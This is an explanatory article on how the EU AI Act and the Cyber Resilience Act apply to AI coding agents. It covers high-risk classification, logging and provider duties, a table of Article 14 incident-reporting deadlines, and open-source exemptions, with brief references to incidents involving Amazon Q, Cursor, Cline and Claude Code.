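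A coding agent can become high-risk under the EU AI Act if its purpose changes. Annex III covers systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, which could include a coding agent that a company has turned into a tool for rating developers from their session logs. Article 25 can then make that company the provider, with the provider's duties. An open-source licence would not exempt the agent, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems excludes high-risk ones. Using an ordinary agent to write code for a medical device does not by itself make the agent high-risk, although the device's maker has its own duties to test and document the software.

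Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't give the public a right to read the logs, and it doesn't list system prompts or messages between agents among what every log must contain. Whether a log with encrypted instructions would satisfy the article depends on whether people could still use it to identify risks and monitor the system.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train the model and to keep technical documentation for the authorities. These rules cover the model, not the client that a company builds around it.

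The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, reaches coding agents much more directly. It covers software that a company supplies commercially in the EU, along with server functions that the product needs and that the maker designed or commissioned. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. Article 14 sets these deadlines, which mostly run from the moment the maker becomes aware of the problem:

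| Step | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | One month after the fuller notification |

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to limit the damage.

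Under these rules, a case like Amazon Q's would probably count as a severe incident, because the definition includes events that could introduce malicious code into a product. AWS would have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and also inform the affected users, which it was slow to do in 2025. The malicious Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace appeared after the duties had begun. Which company would have had to report it depends on how the attacker published it, and OpenSourceMalware could not establish that.

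Most of the flaws that security researchers reported to makers in 2025 and 2026 would not have triggered the duty. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it against a system without the owner's permission, so a researcher's private demonstration doesn't qualify. Cline could therefore have left Mindgard's emails unanswered without breaching Article 14. From 11 December 2027, makers will also have to provide a contact address for reporting vulnerabilities, handle them without delay and disclose those they have fixed.

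The law exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. A hobbyist's fork would normally qualify. Codex is free to download, but it probably would not qualify because OpenAI uses it to sell access to its models.

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act imposes a general duty to publish a coding agent's system prompt or announce changes to it. The 25-word limit in Claude Code made the agent's work worse but was not a security flaw, so Anthropic would not have had to report it under the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not cover Claude Code in ordinary use.
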